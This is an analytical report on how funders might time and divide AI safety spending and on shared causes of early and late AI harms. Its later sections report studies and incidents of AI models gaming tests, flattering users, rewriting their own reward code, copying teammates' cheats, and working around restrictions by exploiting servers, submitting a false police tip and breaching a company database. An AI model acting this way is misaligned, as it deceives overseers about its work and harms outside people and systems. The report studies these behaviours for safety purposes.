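The logarithm is a poor fit for problems that include a lot of routine work that nobody can skip. If a solution needs at least 1,000 units of work and an early arrival leaves time for only 900, extra work to prepare for early arrival achieves nothing until it adds the missing 100 units.

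### How fast to spend the money

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, used an S-shaped curve instead, on which the first money spent does little, the next does a lot and the last does little again. Their model has a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk. The funder can spend it on safety research or on influence over AI developers, and saves the rest at interest. Research and influence together determine how prepared people are. The model looks for the spending plan that maximises

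U = ∫ Q(t) p(t) e^(−dt) dt

where Q(t) is the chance of a good outcome if AGI arrives at time t, p(t) is the probability density for arrival at that time, and d is a discount rate, set at 2% a year. The discount covers other catastrophes that would make the work useless. The table shows roughly what share of its money the funder should have spent each year up to 2030.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
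|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer put the actual rate at no more than 3%. The date matters most when the problem is hard. A funder who expects a hard problem in 2030 must try to reach the steep part of the curve at once, while one who expects it in 2050 can save and reach it later. Planning well is also worth more when time is short. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best plan raised the model's measure of success by 39% for a medium problem in 2030, but by less than 2% for a hard one in 2050.

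I would trust the direction of these results much more than the percentages.

The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook guessed their values, some after about five minutes' thought. The starting sum of $4 billion came from an estimate of the money available to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. More than half of that money was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the following month. With a much smaller starting sum, the best strategy in the model is to save more. The model also assumes that spending cannot delay AGI. Cook and Corlouer considered its biggest weakness to be its poor handling of research funded by others.

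They also tested whether a funder should ever plan for a date other than the one it expects. A funder that expected AGI early seldom benefited from planning for a late arrival. But planning for an early arrival could be worthwhile even for a funder that expected AGI around 2050, if influence over developers was hard to replace with research and either faded quickly or soon became expensive. Cook guessed that such influence loses half its value in just under three years.

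### Whether early arrival offers more leverage

People in AI safety call the expected arrival dates of AI "timelines". They use "leverage" to mean how much good an effort would do if AI arrived at a particular time, regardless of how likely that time is. People planning careers and grants now face the practical question of whether short timelines offer more leverage.

*Timelines to what?*, a 2026 post on the Substack of the funder Coefficient Giving, considers whether someone should start a two-year master's degree in January 2027. The degree would make them 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036. The post assigns 15% of the importance of all future decisions about AI to the years before 2029, 45% to 2029–2036 and 40% to later years. A student would miss the first 15 points and gain 40% of the next 45, or 18 points, so the degree is slightly better than starting work immediately.

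The post then adjusts for leverage by tripling the weight of the years before 2029, on the grounds that fewer people would be working on the problem and that they could aim their efforts more precisely at known companies, techniques and political leaders. By delaying, the student now loses 45 points to gain 18, and so should start work at once. Any multiplier above 1.2 would have changed the answer. The multiplier of three came from an internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and the post concedes that its numbers may be "totally wrong".

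Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) makes the case for working on scenarios with later dates. More time allows money and skilled people to accumulate and researchers to understand the problem better. The paper also estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than if that happens by 2027, mainly because a small group is more likely to seize extreme power if automation comes early. To justify concentrating on 2027, a person would have to be able to reduce takeover risk by 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in that scenario as in the later one.

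Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet that condition. Funders may not, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two, and they may do better to plan for about 2035. Treating the two groups differently seems sensible whether or not one accepts the estimates, because funders can save money for later years while researchers can't save their working time.

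In *Broad Timelines*, Ord wants governments and universities to do more to prepare for the early arrival of transformative AI, but suspects that specialists in AI risk already favor such preparation and undervalue work that takes five years or more to produce results. A book, for example, takes about five years to have an effect. If there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Anyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecast would have to discount the book's value much more.

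### The date when work has to begin

The deadline for starting work on a harm depends on both when the harm is expected and the lead time, which is how long the work takes to become useful. If one harm is expected in 2045 and takes 15 years to prepare for, and another is expected in 2031 and takes one year, work on both has to start by 2030.

Building a community of AI safety researchers in China is an example of early work against a late harm. Forethought thinks this would probably take a long time and would matter most if advanced AI arrives late, when China is more likely to be in the lead. A funder who put off every risk expected in the 2040s until that decade would probably start too late. AI governance also suggests that new fields grow slowly. Ord recalls Allan Dafoe trying to found that field about ten years ago, and it now has hundreds of practitioners.

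Lead times can matter within a single company too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company whose AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything in 18 months. A regulator limits the monthly risk of an irreversible loss of control and allows at most 12 months of delay. Without new safety knowledge, the final system would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows. Meeting the limit means halving the danger about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the company puts all its computing power into safety research, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. At the 5% share that the scenario treats as normal, the work would take about 47 months by the same formula, but only 30 are available, including the delay. The company therefore has to start preparing early for danger that mostly comes near the end.

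Gan also quantified the choice Ord had described by testing when the company should pause development for a year of safety research. If research is equally productive throughout and its results stay useful, the best time to pause is immediately, which cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Waiting helps noticeably only if stronger models triple the productivity of safety research and half of what people learn early stops being useful. In that case the best time is about nine months in, but waiting until then only lowers the probability of catastrophe from 30% to 27%.

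A companion paper, Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), finds that safety research should get more computing power relative to customers early on, unless the research's productivity grows by more than about 5.5% a month. Both papers take their risk figures from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

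Some preparations for a risk take longer than the time left before it is expected to arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends evaluation standards, monitoring and safety research, but accepts that many such preparations may not be ready if human-level AI arrives by 2029. A funder who expects it by then has a good reason to choose quicker projects, even if slower ones would eventually do more.

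### Separate plans and separate budgets

These models justify using dates to decide how fast to spend, when to start, and whether to choose a quick project or a slow one. They also justify giving early arrival more weight than its probability alone would warrant. All of this requires a range of dates for a given risk, but not a near-term or long-term label.

Funders cannot use the models to decide whether fraud or loss of control deserves more money. Cotton-Barratt measured every benefit as a chance of averting an existential catastrophe, to avoid weighing existential risks against more ordinary concerns. The appendix extends the formulas to any two existential risks, but that still leaves out most harms that people call near-term.

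Cotton-Barratt suggested a portfolio of separate efforts for early and late arrival, because the useful work may be quite different in each case. This is the closest any of these models comes to supporting separate budgets, but it doesn't support permanent ones. In the direct-value model, working on early arrival loses its advantage once people put 3.3 times as much into it, so the right division changes as funding shifts.

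Separate budgets could also exclude work that helps in both cases. With the same medians, specialised work is worth 3.3 if aimed at early arrival and 1 if aimed at late arrival, while a project 80% as effective in each case is worth 0.8 × (3.3 + 1) = 3.44. Both programmes could still choose specialised work over such a project, as with the monitoring tools in the foundation example. How often that happens depends on how many such projects exist, which depends on whether early and late harms share causes.

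## How one cause can produce both early and late harms

The best-known argument that early and late AI harms are connected is in Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They argued that people who worry about the long term should take an interest in present issues, because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could significantly affect later outcomes. People who work on present issues could in turn use the other group's forecasts and contingency planning. The argument leaves open how the harms are connected, and there are at least three possibilities.

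Early and late harms may have the same cause. If companies release AI systems without testing them properly, a chatbot may give someone dangerous medical advice this year, and people may lose control of a far more capable system in 2035. Both harms would result from poor testing, rather than one causing the other, so better testing might prevent both.

An early harm can also help cause a late one. Stix and Maas point out in *Bridging the gap* that near-term problems affect how vulnerable a society is to later dangers. If AI-made disinformation wears down trust in public bodies, a government may struggle to get people to follow emergency measures ten years later. Preventing or repairing the early harm, whatever its cause, then reduces the late one.

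Finally, early rules can shape later ones. Stix and Maas expected AI policy to become more rigid as public perceptions and commercial interests settled, so early ways of framing the subject might last. A law that makes AI systems identify themselves, such as California's B.O.T. law, can apply however capable the systems become, while a rule about one technique may be useless once developers abandon it. Early rules can also do lasting damage if legislators copy a weak reporting rule for chatbots into the law on much more dangerous systems.

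The argument about budgets depends mostly on shared causes, which safety engineers have studied for decades.

### Common-cause failure in nuclear power

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables several components meant to back each other up. Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, either of which is enough, and each has a 1% chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. But if one failure in 20 comes from something that stops both pumps, such as the same maintenance mistake, that alone creates a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing both. An engineer who studied each pump separately could get the 1% right and still underestimate the chance of losing both about sixfold.

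In 1992 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated how much common causes mattered at five nuclear plants. Its staff set the common-cause terms in existing risk models of the plants to zero and recalculated how often the reactor core would be damaged. The estimated frequency fell by 12% at Peach Bottom and 59% at LaSalle, and by about a third on average.

Nobody can remove every common cause, so the NRC assumed that practical measures would deal with half of the problem. Under that assumption, the measures would cut total risk by about 6% at Peach Bottom and 30% at LaSalle. A funder who learns that two AI harms share a cause therefore needs to know how much of each harm comes from it.

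A fault in one component is evidence about the others. When inspectors find a deficiency in one part, analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adjust the estimated probability that the same problem could disable all the parts that back it up, and this adjustment often accounts for much of the deficiency's importance. Early AI failures could similarly be evidence about later ones. A company that discovers a model hiding its mistakes should raise its estimate of the probability that later models trained by the same method will hide theirs.

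The comparison with AI has limits. Backup pumps are often nearly identical, and the NRC built a database of common-cause events at American plants from 1980 to 1995, but nobody has records of late AI harms. The NRC also suggested looking for failures that cluster in time, since a cluster can reveal a common cause. That method doesn't help when the harms are decades apart.

### A choice between three projects

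*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) recommends addressing short-term and long-term AI risks together, to make "inefficient specialisation" less likely. The foundation example at the start of this report was a simple case of such inefficiency. If we express each project's effect as a percentage of the loss, we can see what happens when late harms are much larger than early ones.

Suppose a funder expects 100 units of early harm and 100 units of late harm, weighted by likelihood. Three projects cost the same, and the funder can afford two.

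| Project | Effect | Saved if late loss is 100 | Saved if late loss is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Removes 12% of early loss | 12 | 12 |
| B | Removes 12% of late loss | 12 | 120 |
| C | Removes 8% of both | 16 | 88 |

If both losses are 100 and the funder splits the money between two programmes, the officer for early harms compares A's saving of 12 with C's 8, and the officer for late harms compares B's 12 with C's 8. Each ranks C lower, so the funder pays for A and B and saves 24. Someone in charge of the whole budget would credit C with 16 and fund it alongside A or B, saving 28.

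This assumes a transfer rate of 1, meaning that C works as well against late harms as against early ones. If the transfer rate is t, C saves 8 + 8t, which beats A or B only if t is more than 0.5. At a rate of 0.25, C saves only 10, so the two separate programmes make the right choice.

The funder doesn't need to know the exact rate, because the expected saving depends only on the rate's expected value. Suppose there is a 60% chance that C works fully against late harms and a 40% chance that it does nothing against them. The expected rate is 0.6, so C is still worth funding, but its expected gain over A and B is only 0.8 units. Finding out the true rate before choosing would raise the expected gain to 2.4 units, which is a good reason to pay for experiments on whether measures transfer.

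People who worry about existential risk often think late harms would be far worse than early ones. If the late loss is 1,000, B saves 120, C saves 88 and A saves 12. B now saves the most, but C still saves more than A, and B and C together save 208, against 132 for A and B. C also needs much less transfer than before to save more than A, because it now saves 8 + 80t, which exceeds 12 once t passes 0.05.

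But a larger late loss also raises the value of projects that compete with C. A fourth project that removes 10% of the late loss and none of the early loss would save 100 units and be funded instead of C. With equal losses, it would have saved only 10. A funder who pools the money and believes late harms are ten times as large could therefore fund no cross-cutting work and nothing aimed at early harms. Pooling helps cross-cutting work most when the two losses are similar in size.

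This result also assumes that the funder can measure both losses in the same unit, which is hard when one is fraud and the other is human extinction. It assumes too that nobody else is about to pay for the projects and that their savings can be added together. If C fixes some of the same problems as the project it joins, the pair saves less than 28. If the overlap exceeds 4 units, A and B are the better pair.

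The funder might not need to merge the programmes. If half the money buys half the effect, each officer could pay for half of C and spend the rest on half of their own favourite. Each programme would then save 8 units through C and 6 through A or B, for a total of 28 across both. The officers would have to tell each other about projects like C and agree to share the cost, but that is a much smaller change than abolishing the two programmes.

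### Early harms that build up

The example also treats the two losses as separate. If early harms help to cause late ones, project A also prevents some of the late loss, and its officer has undervalued the project. If the late loss is 1,000 units, preventing just 1% of it would mean that A saves 22 units instead of 12.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives the most developed account of how one cause could produce both early and late harms. A decisive existential risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The usual example is a superintelligent AI that is told to make paperclips and takes over the world's resources to make as many as possible. An accumulative existential risk comes from smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until some event triggers a collapse it can't recover from.

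The two would also spread differently. The paperclip AI is a single system that harms almost every part of society, and each computer it takes over makes it better at taking over more. In an accumulative catastrophe, many different AI systems each damage a part of society, such as the labour market or the news, and damage in one part worsens the damage in others.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance is everywhere. Fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and hackers have turned insecure household devices into networks for attacking infrastructure. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too divided and distrustful to restore order, and regional conflicts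 grow into larger wars.

No single AI system in this scenario could have ended civilization. If catastrophe could happen this way, some work on fraud, privacy and disinformation also addresses existential risk, however its funders classify it. Kasirzadeh wants research on how social harms compound to get as much attention as research on how a superintelligence might fail.

The weakest step in the scenario is the last one, from collapse to permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but most societies recovered from it, so it does little to support the claim that a collapse would be permanent.

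Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and how to quantify the risk, and the value of early work depends heavily on both. Suppose, as a simplification, that each of the scenario's five groups of social harm has an independent 50% chance of becoming severe, and that a project lowers one group's chance to 44%, a 12% reduction. If collapse requires all five to be severe, the chance of collapse also falls by 12%, so the transfer rate is 1. If one severe group is enough, the chance of collapse falls by only about 0.4%, and the transfer rate is about 0.03. The scenario seems closer to the case where all five are needed, but nobody has shown that real societies work that way.

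*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) makes an earlier and more modest argument that AI can add to existential risk without being the source of the catastrophe. It uses Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, which is something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, without being such a catastrophe itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might lead them to build or use worse weapons.

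Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen drew a diagram connecting existing effects of AI to recognised sources of existential risk:

- Competition over AI could raise tensions between states, making them more likely to use nuclear or biological weapons.
- Social media algorithms that promote divisive or false material could make it harder for people to agree on a response to a pandemic or to climate change.
- AI surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely.
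- An AI arms race could encourage developers to skimp on safety, with catastrophic results if they were still doing so when someone built human-level AI.

Skimping on safety could also count as a shared cause. A developer that drops tests to release a product sooner may harm its users this year, and the same habit could be disastrous with a much more capable system. The other three routes depend on one event leading to another. They could fail at any step, so a funder would have to estimate the likelihood of each step separately.

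Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively suggest that rivalry between states is the most important effect to study, because it acts on five of their six sources of risk, whereas surveillance acts on only one. They rightly call such conclusions "highly uncertain". Counting connections doesn't measure their strength. If AI surveillance made a permanent dictatorship much more likely, while AI rivalry raised five other risks very slightly, surveillance would be more important to study.

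Their diagram also can't show whether present AI raises existential risk overall, because they deliberately left out most of AI's benefits. In cybersecurity, for instance, AI helps both attackers and defenders. The diagram doesn't separate what AI adds from what would have happened anyway, either. The United States and China would be rivals without AI, so a funder should count only the extra tension that AI creates. These gaps don't refute the argument, but they reduce it to a list of plausible connections of unknown size. A funder could use the list to decide what to investigate, but it offers little basis for dividing a budget.

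### When the cause or the remedy does not carry over

Some late harms may have causes that barely exist today. People with enough time and expertise can usually judge whether an AI system has done its work properly. If a system becomes much more capable than its overseers, they may approve harmful work because they can't tell it is harmful. A project that trained people to spot AI errors could therefore prevent a great deal of early harm but do almost nothing to prevent this later harm.

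*Bridging the gap* acknowledges a broader version of this worry, that future systems may differ so much from present ones that current research will be irrelevant. Stix and Maas reply that few people seem to hold this view deeply. But an unpopular view can still be correct, and this one is probably more correct for some measures than for others.

In some fields, AI systems are already more capable than the people overseeing them. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams reported is too long for anyone to check by reading, but computers can check it. No such checker exists for a business plan or foreign policy advice. Researchers can therefore start studying now how to oversee a more capable system, and experiments on model training and supervision offer some evidence about which measures would carry over.

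Another objection is that some early harms are deliberate. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite research showing that governments ranging from closed autocracies to advanced democracies have adopted AI surveillance. They also report that Ring, Amazon's doorbell company, formed partnerships with more than 2,000 American police departments and advised officers on persuading reluctant residents to share footage. Surveillance systems like these may be doing exactly what their buyers want. Work on misalignment, which aims to make AI do what its developers and users intend, would not reduce the harm and might make it worse. A misalignment project that removed 8% of the late loss but added 2% to the early loss would save only 6 of the original units, half as much as A or B.

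Deliberate harms can still share a political cause with later ones. Weak limits on what governments may do with AI could allow intrusive surveillance now and a permanent dictatorship later. Stix and Maas list restrictions on opaque tools for shaping people's behaviour and values among the policies that both communities could support. Those focused on near-term harms might back the restrictions to protect privacy and personal autonomy, while those focused on long-term risks might want to stop one generation from imposing its values on all later ones. Researchers have to settle case by case how far misuse and gaps in outside oversight connect early and late harms.

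Two harms that share a cause may still need different remedies. Suppose commercial pressure leads a company to release a faulty medical chatbot and, years later, an AI that nobody can control. The prospect of paying compensation could discourage the company from releasing the chatbot. It would do much less to prevent human extinction, because nobody would survive to sue. Kasirzadeh likewise proposes different governance for the two types of existential risk. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, the proposal is to have many bodies monitor particular sectors and share their findings, as financial regulators do.

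A remedy can also work in mild conditions and fail in severe ones. The NRC warned that a valve may pass a test and then fail in an emergency, when the pressure difference across it is large. AI monitoring tools could have the same weakness if developers tested them only on systems that were not trying to evade them. Good results against early harms would then make the transfer rate look higher than it is.

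Some measures could still help at both horizons. Baum proposed three: encouraging AI researchers to care about benefiting society, technical research on making any AI more beneficial, and policies that apply to all AI. These categories are broad, and the transfer rate could be high for one project and zero for another in the same category.

Stix and Maas suggest that the two communities use what lawyers call an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. They warn that such an agreement may break down as AI changes, and that a careless one may commit people to "responsible AI development" without committing them to any action. They propose tying each agreement to a concrete policy, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. If a project claims to address both early and late harms, funders could similarly ask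 its proposers which early harm and which late harm it would reduce, and what change in AI systems would stop it from working.

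## Shared causes in how models are trained and supervised

Of the proposed shared causes, the way developers train AI models is the easiest to test, because researchers can deliberately build a fault into the training and see what the model does. The suspected fault is that developers train models with checks that capture only some of what they want, and nobody can simply look inside a finished model to see what it has learned. For now, that can leave a programmer with code that passes its tests but doesn't work. In a far more capable system, it could lead to misalignment that nobody notices until the system has done serious damage.

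### How a model learns to pass the check

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model to produce more attempts like the high-scoring ones. The grader can be a person, a set of software tests or another AI model. Because the training program uses only the score, it reinforces a wrong answer that receives a high score just as it would a correct one.

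Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at hard programming tasks. In 990 of them it tries to do the work, and 20% of those pass. In the other 10 it finds a shortcut that satisfies the tests without doing the work. The grader passes 198 honest attempts and 10 shortcuts, so shortcuts are 1% of attempts but nearly 5% of passes. If each new batch of attempts has the same share of shortcuts as the passes from the last one, and the pass rate for honest attempts stays at 20%, shortcuts make up 20% of attempts after two rounds of training and 56% after three.

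On easier tasks, where 80% of honest attempts pass, shortcuts would still be only about 2% after three rounds. A grader that caught 80% of the shortcuts on the hard tasks would also keep them from spreading, because they would pass no more often than honest attempts. But if only 2% of honest attempts passed, the grader would have to catch 98% of the shortcuts. Developers who set harder tasks therefore need better graders, even though harder work is more difficult to grade. A more capable model also solves more tasks honestly, so the problem won't necessarily grow with capability, but it is likely to be worst on tasks at the limit of what a model can do.

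Developers can't easily check whether a model has learned to solve tasks or to satisfy tests. Training produces billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably determine a model's aim from them. The two kinds of model behave differently only where the tests are wrong, and a developer who knew about those errors would have fixed them.

A model's own account of its behavior is also unreliable. Many models write out their reasoning before they act. In July 2026, Anthropic relied on this reasoning to explain why its models had attacked real computer systems during security tests. The models had written that the systems were simulated, and the company inferred that they believed it. In September, after further analysis, Anthropic concluded that the reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about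 a model's beliefs based only on what the model wrote.

### From a cleaning robot to coding agents

Amodei, Olah and colleagues gave reward hacking, as they called it, its best-known early treatment in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Their example was a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and might therefore disable its own vision. They also discussed how to supervise a system when checking all of its work is impractical. They argued that people could discuss such accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios, so the paper described a cause of harm without specifying when the harm would occur.

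Most examples at the time were curiosities. For example, OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle in one place, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and outscored human players by about 20% without finishing the race.

Within ten years, reward hacking was affecting ordinary users. A coding agent may write a program that returns the answers the tests expect and fails on everything else, so the user gets software that only looks finished. By May 2025 Anthropic was testing for reward hacking before release, and its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 names it as a specific risk.

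Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how often agents cheat when they can't complete a task honestly. Each programming problem included a test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade bypassing the tests and asked agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Among agents working alone, all running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% cheated.

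### Flattery as a way to score well

When people grade a model's answers, the model can raise its score by agreeing with users and praising them, which researchers call sycophancy. This comes from the same kind of flaw as the coding shortcuts, because the score measures people's approval, which usually but not always goes with good advice.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

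OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. So OpenAI relied on approval both to train the model and, in part, to decide whether the training had worked.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested whether habits like this could lead to something worse. They trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded gaming, progressing from agreeing with a user's politics to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. Then they gave the models access to the code that set their own reward, which the training had never covered. The models rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 700. The researchers had deliberately made the training easy to game, so the rate is weak evidence of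 how often an ordinary model would do this. The result does link flattery, which most people would call a near-term fault, to tampering with the means of control.

Analysts often handle those two faults separately. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models excluded sycophancy and the hard-coding of test answers. A report on one danger needs a limited scope, but the experiment by Denison and colleagues is a reason to look at whether the milder faults predict the serious one.

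### When a narrow fault becomes a broad one

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues found a more surprising link, between training on a narrow fault and broad misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without disclosing them, then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. "Emergent misalignment" has since become the usual name for this effect.

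The reason for the bad code seemed to matter. In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the broader misalignment did not appear even though the code was the same. One interpretation is that a model picks up a general disposition when it is trained to deceive users, but not when it is trained to help a teacher.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect with other kinds of data: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

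In both of these studies the researchers wrote or collected bad examples on purpose. Anthropic's study of November 2025 came closer to how companies train models. Models that discovered reward hacks while learning to code in Anthropic's own training environments went on to show misaligned behaviour elsewhere, according to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment outside those environments and found some of the same effect. Vaid cites four studies, including Anthropic's, in which reward hacking learned on some tasks spread to unrelated ones.

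These experiments give the shared-cause claim its best support so far, because a single fault in training produces both bad code and the kind of hostility to human control that people worry about in later systems. The evidence is weaker on how much of the later harm would arise this way. A model that says AI should rule has not yet acted on that statement, and much of the measurement relies on short answers to questions that researchers chose. A developer might also notice such answers and retrain the model before releasing it.

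### Cheating that spreads between agents

Weak supervision can also affect models after training. In 17 experiments covering 20,111 agents, Vaid mostly studied teams that shared a record of their members' submissions. An automatic check marked a submission as accepted if it passed all the tests, one of which was faulty.

In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid found that one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, accounted for most of the increase from 7%. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, while 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it. Once a teammate's cheat had appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

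Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. An AI reviewer approved just one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record broke the rule themselves. Vaid suggests two explanations. An accepted cheat may act as permission, and any visible cheat, accepted or not, also provides a method that works. Other changes to what agents saw had very uneven effects:

| What agents saw in addition | Model | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
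|---|---|---|---|
| A line reporting that an audit had reversed the acceptance | gpt-5.6-luna | 96% | 68% |
| A note admitting that the test was faulty | gpt-5.6-luna | 95% | 81% |
| The same note | gpt-4.1 | 86% | 44% |
| The same note | gpt-5.6-terra | 61% | 32% |
| A teammate's warning about a cheat with no label | gpt-5.6-luna | 64% | 21% |

The effect of a warning depended heavily on its timing. In a direct comparison, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% after the same warning about an accepted one. When the cheat had no label, 2 out of 80 agents cheated after two warnings, compared with 12 after one.

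The cheating did not always last. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the second, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The models' parameters never changed, so none of these results show permanent misalignment.

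Not every model cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid suspects that differences in alignment training partly explain this, though another study found that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Cheating has also spread among agents when no one planted the cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs with a shared library. One agent found a weakness in the checker, its false proofs entered the library automatically, and the group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it isn't yet clear how strongly cheating spreads this way. In one case, agents probably found the shared message board only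 because they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid avoided that problem by controlling which agents saw a cheat, but studied only programming tasks with a single faulty test.

### Working around restrictions on real websites

Laboratory tasks encourage cheating, so it matters whether models behave similarly elsewhere. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude models acting on real websites in ways the company had not intended. They ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed a limit on what they could fetch. The company judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact.

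Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that a model which can't complete its task works around a restriction instead of stopping. One model couldn't reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis, so it exploited flaws in the university's server. Like Vaid's agents, it could have stopped and reported the problem.

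Poorly specified instructions may explain the case that received the most attention better than a flawed reward does. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to make up and perform example tasks on random web pages, and it sent an invented murder tip to the police. Its instructions did not rule out submitting forms, and Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reported a separate case in which a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped first.

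More serious incidents had occurred during cybersecurity tests. In one, Claude Mythos 5 was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up left it connected. According to Anthropic's September assessment, the model published harmful software on a public site, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained to enter a real company's database. In separate tests by AISI, the same model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

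Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a scan of recent internal tests found several set-up mistakes that models had used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems. Training may still encourage models to keep trying when they should give up, for example if a developer rewards a model for persisting at a hard security exercise.

Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in the September incidents but found no single root cause. It saw examples of this reasoning during reinforcement learning, but they did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the rewards did not directly encourage it. The company also found no sign that the models had aims beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Many accounts of losing control of AI involve a system with aims of its own, so these incidents are poor evidence for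 that danger.

The incidents are better evidence that a mild fault can become a severe one. Anthropic had already reported milder versions of the same behaviour, such as a model searching for users' passwords and similar credentials. It concluded that the incidents revealed no new kind of misalignment but changed its view of how severe the consequences of the known kinds could be. Someone who had classed the earlier reports as minor present-day faults would have missed their warning of more severe ones.

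### Remedies that carried over and remedies that hid the fault

Denison and colleagues tested whether retraining their models to stop milder gaming, including flattery, would also stop them from tampering with their rewards. The retrained models tampered less often, but some still did it. A researcher who checked only for flattery would have overestimated how well the retraining worked.

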